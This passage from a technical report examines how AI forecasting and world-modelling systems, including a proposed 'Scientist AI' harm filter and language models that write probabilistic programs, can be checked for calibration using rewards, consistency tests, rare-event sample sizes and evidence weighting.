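where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the best confidence to state is p, which gives an expected reward of p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and being honest about its chances.

Log loss would not work in this formula. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that poorly designed rewards of this kind made models less accurate, mainly on harder questions.

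Damani and colleagues trained the model on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Calibration error | Similar questions | Six other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Rewarded only for correct answers | 0.37 | 0.46 |
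| Rewarded for correctness and calibration | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Accuracy on similar questions was almost the same with both rewards, at 63.0% and 62.1%. The calibration reward halved the error on unfamiliar subjects, but at 0.21 it was still seven times as large as on familiar ones. The model was small and old by current standards, and a larger one trained on more subjects might do much better.

Current systems forecast much better than earlier ones. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too small a gap to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20.03. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, AI systems now perform about as well as people with outstanding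 forecasting records, although the human forecasts it used date from 2024. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some of these forecasters objected that many of the questions concern weather, sports and finance, where access to data matters more than judgement.

These results support the direct-training view, because the systems are built on ordinary language models and don't use the Scientist AI's Bayesian objective. They also show that calibration on open questions doesn't require a simulator, as long as the answers eventually become known.

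### Questions that never resolve

For many of the questions put to a Scientist AI, nobody will ever learn the true answer. If a bank hid its losses and nobody caught it, no record will show whether a 70% estimate that it had done so was reasonable. Conditional questions are also hard to check. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of how an election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash, and calls it an open question how well AI forecasters handle such cases. Only one party wins, so forecasts that assume the other party's victory never resolve.

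A safety filter makes this problem worse. Bengio and colleagues want to use the Scientist AI to block actions with a high estimated risk of harm. If the filter works as intended, nobody finds out what the blocked actions would have done. Developers only see outcomes for actions with low estimates, which they can use to show that the filter is too lenient but not that it is too strict. For some harms, they can get around this by running blocked actions in a sealed copy of a computer system, which then serves as a simulator. They can't do this for harms to a financial market, because no such copy of one exists.

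Outcomes from similar cases can still help. *Conformal prediction*, which Simeone and Romano review, adjusts a model's intervals until they cover the desired share of past cases. It guarantees the same average coverage for new cases from the same source, even if the model is wrong. The epidemiologist could use it with real outbreaks whose infection rates later became known. But it is hard to decide what counts as the same source when one question concerns a bank and the next a vaccine. Coverage may also be poor on unusual questions even when the average is right.

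### Consistency between related answers

Answers to related questions can be checked against each other even if the outcomes are never known. Suppose a system gives a probability of 0.70 that a bank hid losses and 0.45 that it did not. These should add up to 1, but their sum is 1.15. Whatever the correct probabilities are, the two errors must total at least 0.15, so at least one answer is off by 0.075 or more. A consistency check can therefore prove that a system is wrong and give a minimum for the error, but not a maximum, because consistent answers can still be inaccurate, as *Latent Coherence* showed.

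Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the Predictor with paraphrases, translations, contradictions and implications. For example, it must not give "the bank hid losses on property loans" a higher probability than "the bank hid losses". These tests need no human labels, so they could run on millions of questions. But the Predictor's training also works by removing inconsistencies, and a test loses much of its value once a system has trained on it. Developers should keep some kinds of checks out of training, such as all translations into one language. If the Predictor also becomes more consistent on those, it has probably learned something more general than how to pass the checks it trained on.

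Consistency is already improving without this training. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) observes that AI forecasting agents now make their probabilities add up to 100%. A year earlier, De Neufville had doubted that language models could compete with the best human forecasters. Calibration training can also help. After it, Damani and colleagues' model less often gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

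### How many cases a rare risk needs

Rare events are hard to check even when every outcome becomes known. Suppose a system puts a certain kind of harm at 1 in 1,000, and researchers want to measure the true rate to within about 10%. In 100,000 cases they should see about 100 events. The random variation in a count of 100 is its square root, 10, which is 10% of the count. In general, for a risk p and a relative error r,

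number of cases ≈ (1 − p) / (p × r²)

For p = 0.001 and r = 0.1, this gives 99,900 cases. With that many, the estimate falls within 10% of the true rate only about two thirds of the time. To raise that to 95%, the researchers would need nearly 400,000 cases.

A test with 965 questions, like the one Turtel and colleagues ran, can reveal very little about such risks. If every question carried a risk of 1 in 1,000, the test would have a 38% chance of containing no events. Even at a risk of 3 in 1,000, the chance would be 5.5%. A filter that underestimated the risk by a factor of three could easily pass the test.

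Engineers deal with this by splitting a rare accident into more common steps. Suppose a disaster requires a pump, a backup and an alarm to fail in turn, and each failure has a 1 in 10 chance once the previous ones have happened. About 2,700 tests of each step, or 8,100 in total, are enough to estimate the overall risk of 1 in 1,000 to within about 10%. The engineers can test the backup on its own, as long as they reproduce the conditions it would face after the pump had failed.

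A general system could split its questions the same way, and the Explainer in the 2026 design would propose the intermediate statements. But the calculation depends on a complete list of steps. If a fire can disable all three devices at once, the true risk may be many times higher, and none of the 8,100 tests will show it. Someone has to know about the fire, and in a narrow model that would be the expert.

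### Turning a probability into a true-or-false claim

Bengio has proposed a way to check probabilities without using outcomes. A forecast of 30% is neither right nor wrong by itself, but the prior, the data and the set of theories together determine exactly one posterior. The statement "the posterior probability of harm is between 0.25 and 0.35" is therefore either true or false, like a statement about the millionth digit of π. It is true in the report's opening example, where the posterior probability is exactly 0.3.

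This separates two kinds of uncertainty. The 0.3 reflects the uncertainty about harm that remains given the evidence. If the network gives a probability of 0.8 that the posterior lies between 0.25 and 0.35, the other 0.2 reflects uncertainty about the network's own calculation, which more computation should reduce. Bengio and colleagues had a similar aim in their 2025 proposal, in which the Scientist AI would learn to estimate how reliable its outputs are.

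To check whether an action is safe, a user can ask whether the probability of harm is below a threshold, and block the action if the answer is "unknown". The 2026 paper adds a safety margin. Suppose the network's answers are always within 2 percentage points of the posterior, and a developer wants to allow only actions with a posterior probability of harm below 5%. The developer can then safely accept any answer below 3%. For a threshold of 1 in 1,000, a margin of 2 points is too wide, because the posterior could be as high as 2% even when the network answers zero. The network would have to be accurate to a small fraction of a percentage point, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how much computation that would take.

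They also prove that if the network converges to the posterior, answers more confident than the posterior become vanishingly rare with training. They point out that this result is about the share of all questions, so individual exceptions can remain. If one answer in 100,000 is wrongly confident, a filter that handles 10 million requests a day will make 100 such mistakes a day.

Even with perfect convergence, the interval method guarantees only that the network's answers match the posterior. In the drug example, a perfect network would correctly assign probability 1 to the posterior predictive probability of recovery lying between 39% and 41%, even though half of all patients recover. Each prior would also have its own correct interval. Bengio and colleagues accept this limit. They consider separately whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to reveal the relevant dangers.

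Like simulation-based calibration, the method tests the calculation and not the model. But in a narrow model, researchers can verify the interval with a formula or long sampling runs. For a question about a bank, the claim about the posterior is true or false in principle, but nobody can compute which. The network would have to learn to judge such claims from small problems with exact answers, then judge them in problems far too large to check.

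### Separating errors of calculation from errors about the world

A forecast can miss the true rate because the network approximated the posterior poorly or because the posterior itself is wrong. Resolved outcomes show only the combined error, so an experiment to separate the two would need outcomes and, for some of the questions, exact posteriors.

Researchers could collect records from about 50 fields, including loans, aircraft maintenance, insurance claims and court cases. Some should concern hidden facts that came out later, such as diagnoses that an autopsy confirmed or refuted. None of the records should be public, so that no model has seen the answers. The researchers would train a current language model with log loss on the outcomes from 40 fields and test it on the other ten. They would compare it with the same model without this training and with a narrow model that experts built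 for each test field.

If the trained model were about as well calibrated in the ten new fields as in the 40 familiar ones, and its log loss matched that of the narrow models, calibration would transfer without a simulator. If the untrained model did equally well, no special objective would be necessary, as the direct-training view holds. But if the calibration error rose sharply in new fields, as it did for Damani and colleagues, the researchers should add outcomes from each new field until the error fell again. A general system could feasibly cover a field that needs 50 outcomes, but a field that needs 50,000 would still depend on its own records or a simulator.

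For rare risks, at least some of the fields should have several hundred thousand records each. The system would estimate risks of around 1 in 1,000 without seeing any outcomes from those fields. If most of several dozen such estimates were within a factor of two of the observed rates, developers would have some reason to trust the system on harms that nobody can count, though everyday accidents may be easier to predict than unprecedented disasters.

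Finally, the researchers would write out some of the narrow models and their data in ordinary language and ask the system whether the exact posterior lies in a given interval. If it judged these intervals badly, more computation or better training might help. If it judged them well but its forecasts from the same models missed the real outcomes, the theories or the prior would be wrong, and developers would have to fix those first.

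## Letting a general model write a narrow model for each question

Most questions in ordinary language have no ready-made simulator, but a language model can write one. In a model-writing system, the language model reads a question, chooses a few variables and writes a small probabilistic program about them. Standard inference software then computes the answer. The calculation can be as reliable as in any narrow model, so the main risk is that the language model writes the wrong program.

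### From a question to an answer

*Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) gives the example of a user who has recorded whether it rained on each of 22 days and wants to know if it will rain tomorrow. It rained on eight days, including the last three, and the weather switched between wet and dry only four times.

Suppose the language model writes two programs. The first treats the days as independent, with one unknown chance of rain. The second has two unknown chances, one for days after rain and one for days after dry weather. Both start by treating all values of an unknown chance as equally likely. The first program puts the chance of rain tomorrow at (8 + 1)/(22 + 2), or 0.375. The second bases its forecast on only the days that followed rain. It rained on five of the seven such days in the record, so the answer is (5 + 1)/(7 + 2), or 0.667.

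To weigh the programs against each other, the software computes the *evidence* for each. This is the probability that the program gives to the whole record, averaged over the unknown chances. It is about 1 in 7.4 million for the first program and 1 in 460,000 for the second, so the record favours the second by 16 to 1. If the two programs started with equal weight, the answer is

16/17 × 0.667 + 1/17 × 0.375 = 0.65

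A flat average of the two answers would be 0.52.

Domke used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to write 1,024 programs for this question, and 960 of them ran. The unweighted average of their answers was 0.573. Weighting the programs by evidence raised the average to 0.793, because nearly all the weight went to one program that linked several days in a row.

Some systems also check and revise their programs. If the eight rainy days came in random order, the weather would switch about 10 times, give or take 2. The record has only four switches, which suggests a problem with the first program. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system, MDA, that automates such checks. Its language model only proposes programs, and standard algorithms do all the numerical work. When the current best program predicts or fits the data badly, MDA prompts the language model for new proposals. In one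 simulated chemical reaction, this happened at steps 6 and 15, and the second round produced a law that sharply reduced the error.

### Where a written program helped

Murphy's chemistry benchmark has 57 simulated reactions, whose speed depends on seven inputs such as temperature and acidity. MDA begins with three measurements and chooses 22 more. It needed far fewer measurements to predict new conditions well than a language model that answered directly from the data. It also did better overall than LLM-AutoSciLab, which combines a language model with an automatic search for formulas, though not on every reaction. Murphy gives three examples after 15 measurements, and counts an error below 0.05 as a pass:

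| True law | MDA's error | LLM-AutoSciLab's error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard enzyme law | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| Enzyme law with an inhibitor and a temperature effect | 0.033 | 0.750 |
| Power law | 0.115 | 0.018 |

In the third reaction, the speed keeps rising with the concentration of the starting material, but MDA selected a law in which the speed levels off, as it usually does in enzyme reactions.

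MDA also beat a model answering directly at predicting blood sugar in 30 simulated diabetes patients and the activity of six simulated neurons. Murphy points out that the comparison did not equalize computing power, and MDA had numerical tools that the model answering directly lacked. Given such tools, a current model might write and run a similar program without being told to, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in the protein experiments. The direct-training and model-writing views would then describe the same system.

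Earlier results were less favourable. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in ten simulated environments, with subjects ranging from dugong growth to moral judgements. An agent could run up to ten experiments in each environment before making predictions. One agent was GPT-4o alone. Another, Box's Apprentice, also wrote a statistical program and fitted it to the data. The program did not consistently improve predictions, partly because the Apprentice tended to write models that were too simple, such as straight lines for curved relationships.

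After ten experiments, the language models often predicted better without background knowledge, when Gandhi and colleagues had not told them what the data described. Models that were told sometimes made a strong assumption, such as that a signal faded evenly in all directions from the centre, and kept it even when it didn't fit the data.

Murphy later reran five of these environments with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. Direct answers beat a reimplemented Apprentice on two of them, but MDA beat direct answers on all five. Unlike the Apprentice, MDA keeps several programs and averages over them. This may explain its advantage, but the two systems also choose their experiments differently.

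In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to everyday questions. They wrote short stories about tug-of-war, canoe races and biathlons, and asked people how strong each athlete was, how hard the athlete had tried in a given match and who would win next. Their system used Llama 3.1 70B to translate the story and questions into code, add background knowledge, sketch which variables depend on which, and write the full program. It scored several candidates at most of these stages and kept the best.

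The text in the first experiment described how the variables were related, while the second experiment left most of this to background knowledge. In the third, other participants had added details of their own, such as an injury or an energy drink. The system generally matched people's answers better than the same language model did without a program, and the difference was largest in the third experiment. For the biathlon, the two matched people's answers about equally well.

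Wong and colleagues measured agreement with people rather than accuracy, because they wanted to explain human reasoning. The system could share people's mistake about energy drinks and still score well. The third experiment was small, with nine stories and 20 people judging them. Wong and colleagues expect newer reasoning models to answer these questions better than Llama, but also to write better programs.

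### What stays narrow and what moves

The inference algorithms carry over unchanged. So do many calibration checks, because every program the general model writes can also simulate data. These checks test only the calculation, not the program's assumptions, so the rain program that treats days as independent would pass.

The language model chooses the variables, prior and likelihood that an expert would otherwise choose. In one of the tug-of-war programs, an energy drink multiplies an athlete's pulling strength by 1.3, and a pulled shoulder muscle multiplies it by 0.7. In a canoe program, strong athletes have a 5% chance of making little effort, and weak ones have an 80% chance. Llama supplied all these numbers without using any measurements.

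Murphy's system leaves less to the language model. The chemistry benchmark fixes the seven inputs, and MDA starts with nine standard rate laws. For the neurons, Murphy supplied a standard model of a firing cell and fixed the amount of random noise in its ion channels. With the same proposed mechanisms and the same data, programs that included this noise had 71–81% lower average prediction error than programs that left it out. In a separate test with a very noisy cell, a likelihood that ignored the noise strongly favoured the wrong mechanism. The domain-structure view would predict this, since a badly chosen likelihood could lead the system to reject the right mechanism even if the language model had proposed it.

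### Is uncertainty about the program counted?

The two bank programs from earlier show what a single program can hide. After a run on a bank, the first gave a 71% probability that the bank had hidden losses. The second allowed for false rumours and gave 38%. A run has a probability of 0.14 under the first program and 0.26 under the second, so the run itself is evidence for the second. If they start with equal weight, the combined answer is

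(0.14 × 0.71 + 0.26 × 0.38) / (0.14 + 0.26) = 0.50

Someone who saw only one program would never learn that the answer depended so much on rumours.

Wong and colleagues use one program for each simulated participant, so each participant's answers don't reflect uncertainty about which program is right. They simulated ten participants per story, but report that the programs were too similar and often followed the examples in the prompt too closely. Murphy averages over several programs for blood sugar and neurons but uses only the best one for chemistry.

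A system that averages over hundreds of programs can end up relying on one, because small differences in fit add up over many observations. In Domke's test on opinion polls, one program out of 568 received practically all the weight, with no obvious benefit over an unweighted average. Weighting clearly helped in a harder problem about gold in a rod, where only 71 of 16,384 programs ran on the larger dataset.

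Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, tried another way to set the weights. Their method, *stacking*, chooses weights so that the mixture of programs predicts each observation well when that observation is left out of the fitting. They used data from 20 counties to predict annual losses from natural hazards in 10 others. In the table, a higher prediction score is better.

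| | Largest weight, by evidence | Largest weights, by stacking | Score, by evidence | Score, by stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes | 1.000 | 0.759 and 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland floods | 1.000 | 0.588 and 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfires | 0.998 | 0.666 and 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

For hurricanes, the first method gave one program all the weight, while stacking gave it practically none, yet the scores were almost equal. The first method's near-certainty in that program was therefore unjustified, at least as a guide to prediction. But stacking weights are not probabilities that a program is true, and Bhide and colleagues acknowledge that the weights may not reflect the real uncertainty.

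The weights can also depend on how the language model writes a program. The main example in *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (Xu, 2026) is a standard model of how coaching affected test scores in eight schools. A program can describe each school's effect directly, or as its distance from the average in units of the spread between schools. Both versions define the same model, so they have the same evidence. But the software can only estimate a lower bound on the evidence, and the bound is looser for one version than for the other.

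With a common method, the weights of the two versions differed by a factor of 6.1. With the method Domke used, the factor was 1.9 for the eight schools and 8.9 for a larger problem with 64 groups. If the looser version competed with an equally good, accurately scored theory, its share would fall from 50% to about 34% for the eight schools and 10% for the 64 groups. Xu also examined 360 programs from six language models. Some models always described the effects directly and others never did, so the choice of language model could change which theory wins. Xu's solution is to rewrite each program in several equivalent forms, verify that they match and keep the highest bound, which is closest to the true value.

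Murphy also warns of a distortion when the language model sets a parameter's range after seeing the data. If the data point to a value near 45, narrowing the range from 0–100 to 40–50 can raise the evidence tenfold without improving any prediction. Murphy suggests fixing the ranges in advance or judging a new program only on later data.

None of these repairs accounts for programs that nobody wrote. MDA always divides the full probability among the programs it has. If a developer reserved 20% for unwritten programs in the bank example, the combined answer of 0.50 would become a range from 0.40 to 0.60. Someone would still have to choose the 20%. Asking for more programs may not help if the language model keeps omitting the same cause.

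### Why limited computing power favours chemistry

The Scientist AI may end up closer to these systems than its design suggests. Bengio and colleagues expect limited computing power to favor theories that take less computation to apply, such as chemistry over quantum physics for large molecules. In quantum physics, describing just 50 particles with two possible states each can take about 10^15 numbers. For still larger systems, the same limit would favor biological theories. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the choice of theory should depend on the context, because each approximate theory may be valid only within its own domain.

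A theorem by Domke gives this some mathematical support. Suppose software can only approximate the posterior within each theory, and D measures the error of that approximation. The weights that minimize the overall error are then

weight ∝ prior × evidence × e^(−D)

Suppose the quantum and chemical theories have equal priors, but the quantum theory has ten times the evidence. If D is 5 for the quantum theory and 0 for the chemical one, the quantum theory's weight relative to the chemical theory's is 10 × e^(−5), or about 0.07, so the chemical theory is favored by about 15 to 1.

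Xu's results show a weakness in the argument, since one version of a model received the same penalty just because of how someone had written it. A theory that needs a lot of computation is therefore not always too broad for the question. Chemistry also became accepted because many experiments supported it. A theory of bank failures that needs little computation may have no such support, and would be chosen only because the better theory needed too much computation to apply.

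If the argument holds, the general world model would in practice resemble a collection of narrow ones. Bengio and colleagues expect their prior to favour many small, specialized mechanisms, each with as few variables as possible. The main difference is that a model-writing system writes a new model for each question, while the Scientist AI's mechanisms should all belong to one posterior and share the same statements. In the 2026 design, each theory is formally a single program for the whole world, but no computer could run all of it for one question, so the system would still have to select the relevant parts.

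### Questions that cross fields

Wong and colleagues claim coherence only within a single program. One program might assume that 20% of troubled banks hide losses, while another, written for a slightly different question, assumes 5%. Each would be internally consistent, but a regulator who used both answers could make a decision that neither program supports.

Accurate narrow models can also give a wrong answer when combined. Suppose a flood model correctly gives a valley a 10% chance of a major flood next year, and a financial model correctly gives the local bank a 10% chance of failing. If the two events are independent, the chance of both is 1%. But if floods ruin the farmers who borrow from the bank, so that it fails in half of all flood years, the chance is 5%. Assuming independence would then give a joint estimate that is a fifth of the correct value, even though each model is well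 calibrated in its own field.

A coherence test would not detect this error, because two events that each have a 10% chance can occur together with any probability from 0 to 10%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the parts of a theory may be slightly inconsistent with each other when training is imperfect. A safety margin can help with these small inconsistencies, but a missing link between floods and loans would require a new piece of theory.

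Supporters of model writing can reply that the system should write one program for the whole question. A language model is trained on text about floods and banking, so it may link them more easily than an expert in either field. The third experiment by Wong and colleagues is encouraging because their system included injuries and energy drinks in a model of a sport. But it could not handle details such as an injury that affects only later matches until the researchers gave it code for the order of events.

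Another reply is that fields often affect each other through only a few quantities, so their models can stay separate and pass these along. In the valley, the weather model might pass rainfall to the flood model, but it has to pass the whole distribution. If there is a 10% chance of 200 millimetres of rain and otherwise none, the average is 20 millimetres. If the flood model predicts floods above 100 millimetres and receives only this average, it will put the chance of a flood at zero instead of 10%. Keeping the models separate works when someone knows which quantities to pass on. None of the experiments described here combined models from different sciences, so it is unclear how often a language model would choose the right quantities.

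### A valley with three experts

Researchers could test this by simulating several thousand valleys, each with its own weather, farms and bank. Because they would know every rule, they could calculate the exact probabilities. Experts on weather, farming and banking would each build a narrow model of their part, and a fourth team would combine the three models. The systems under test would receive the same records as the experts, along with documents describing life in the valleys.

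The questions would concern one, two or all three fields. One copy of a current language model would answer directly. Others would write either a single program or 50 programs weighted by evidence or by stacking. Another would write a separate program for each field and then connect them. Every copy should have the same computing budget. The researchers should repeat the test with several language models, in case the result depends on how one model writes programs.

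If the written programs matched the exact probabilities as closely as the experts' joint model did, even on questions about all three fields, that would be the strongest evidence so far for the model-writing view. If they matched the experts within each field but were less accurate on questions that crossed fields, a collection of narrow models would not be enough for a general system. If the direct answers were as accurate as the programs, the programs would mainly be useful as explanations that people can check.

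The researchers would test whether the systems account for their uncertainty about the program by adding a hidden cause that no document mentions, such as an upstream dam that sometimes fails. They would ask each system for a range that should contain the exact probability nine times out of ten. If a system accounts for how badly its programs fit, it should give wider ranges, even if none of those programs includes a dam. If the ranges stayed narrow and missed the exact probabilities, averaging over written programs would not be a safe substitute for an expert who knows about the dam.
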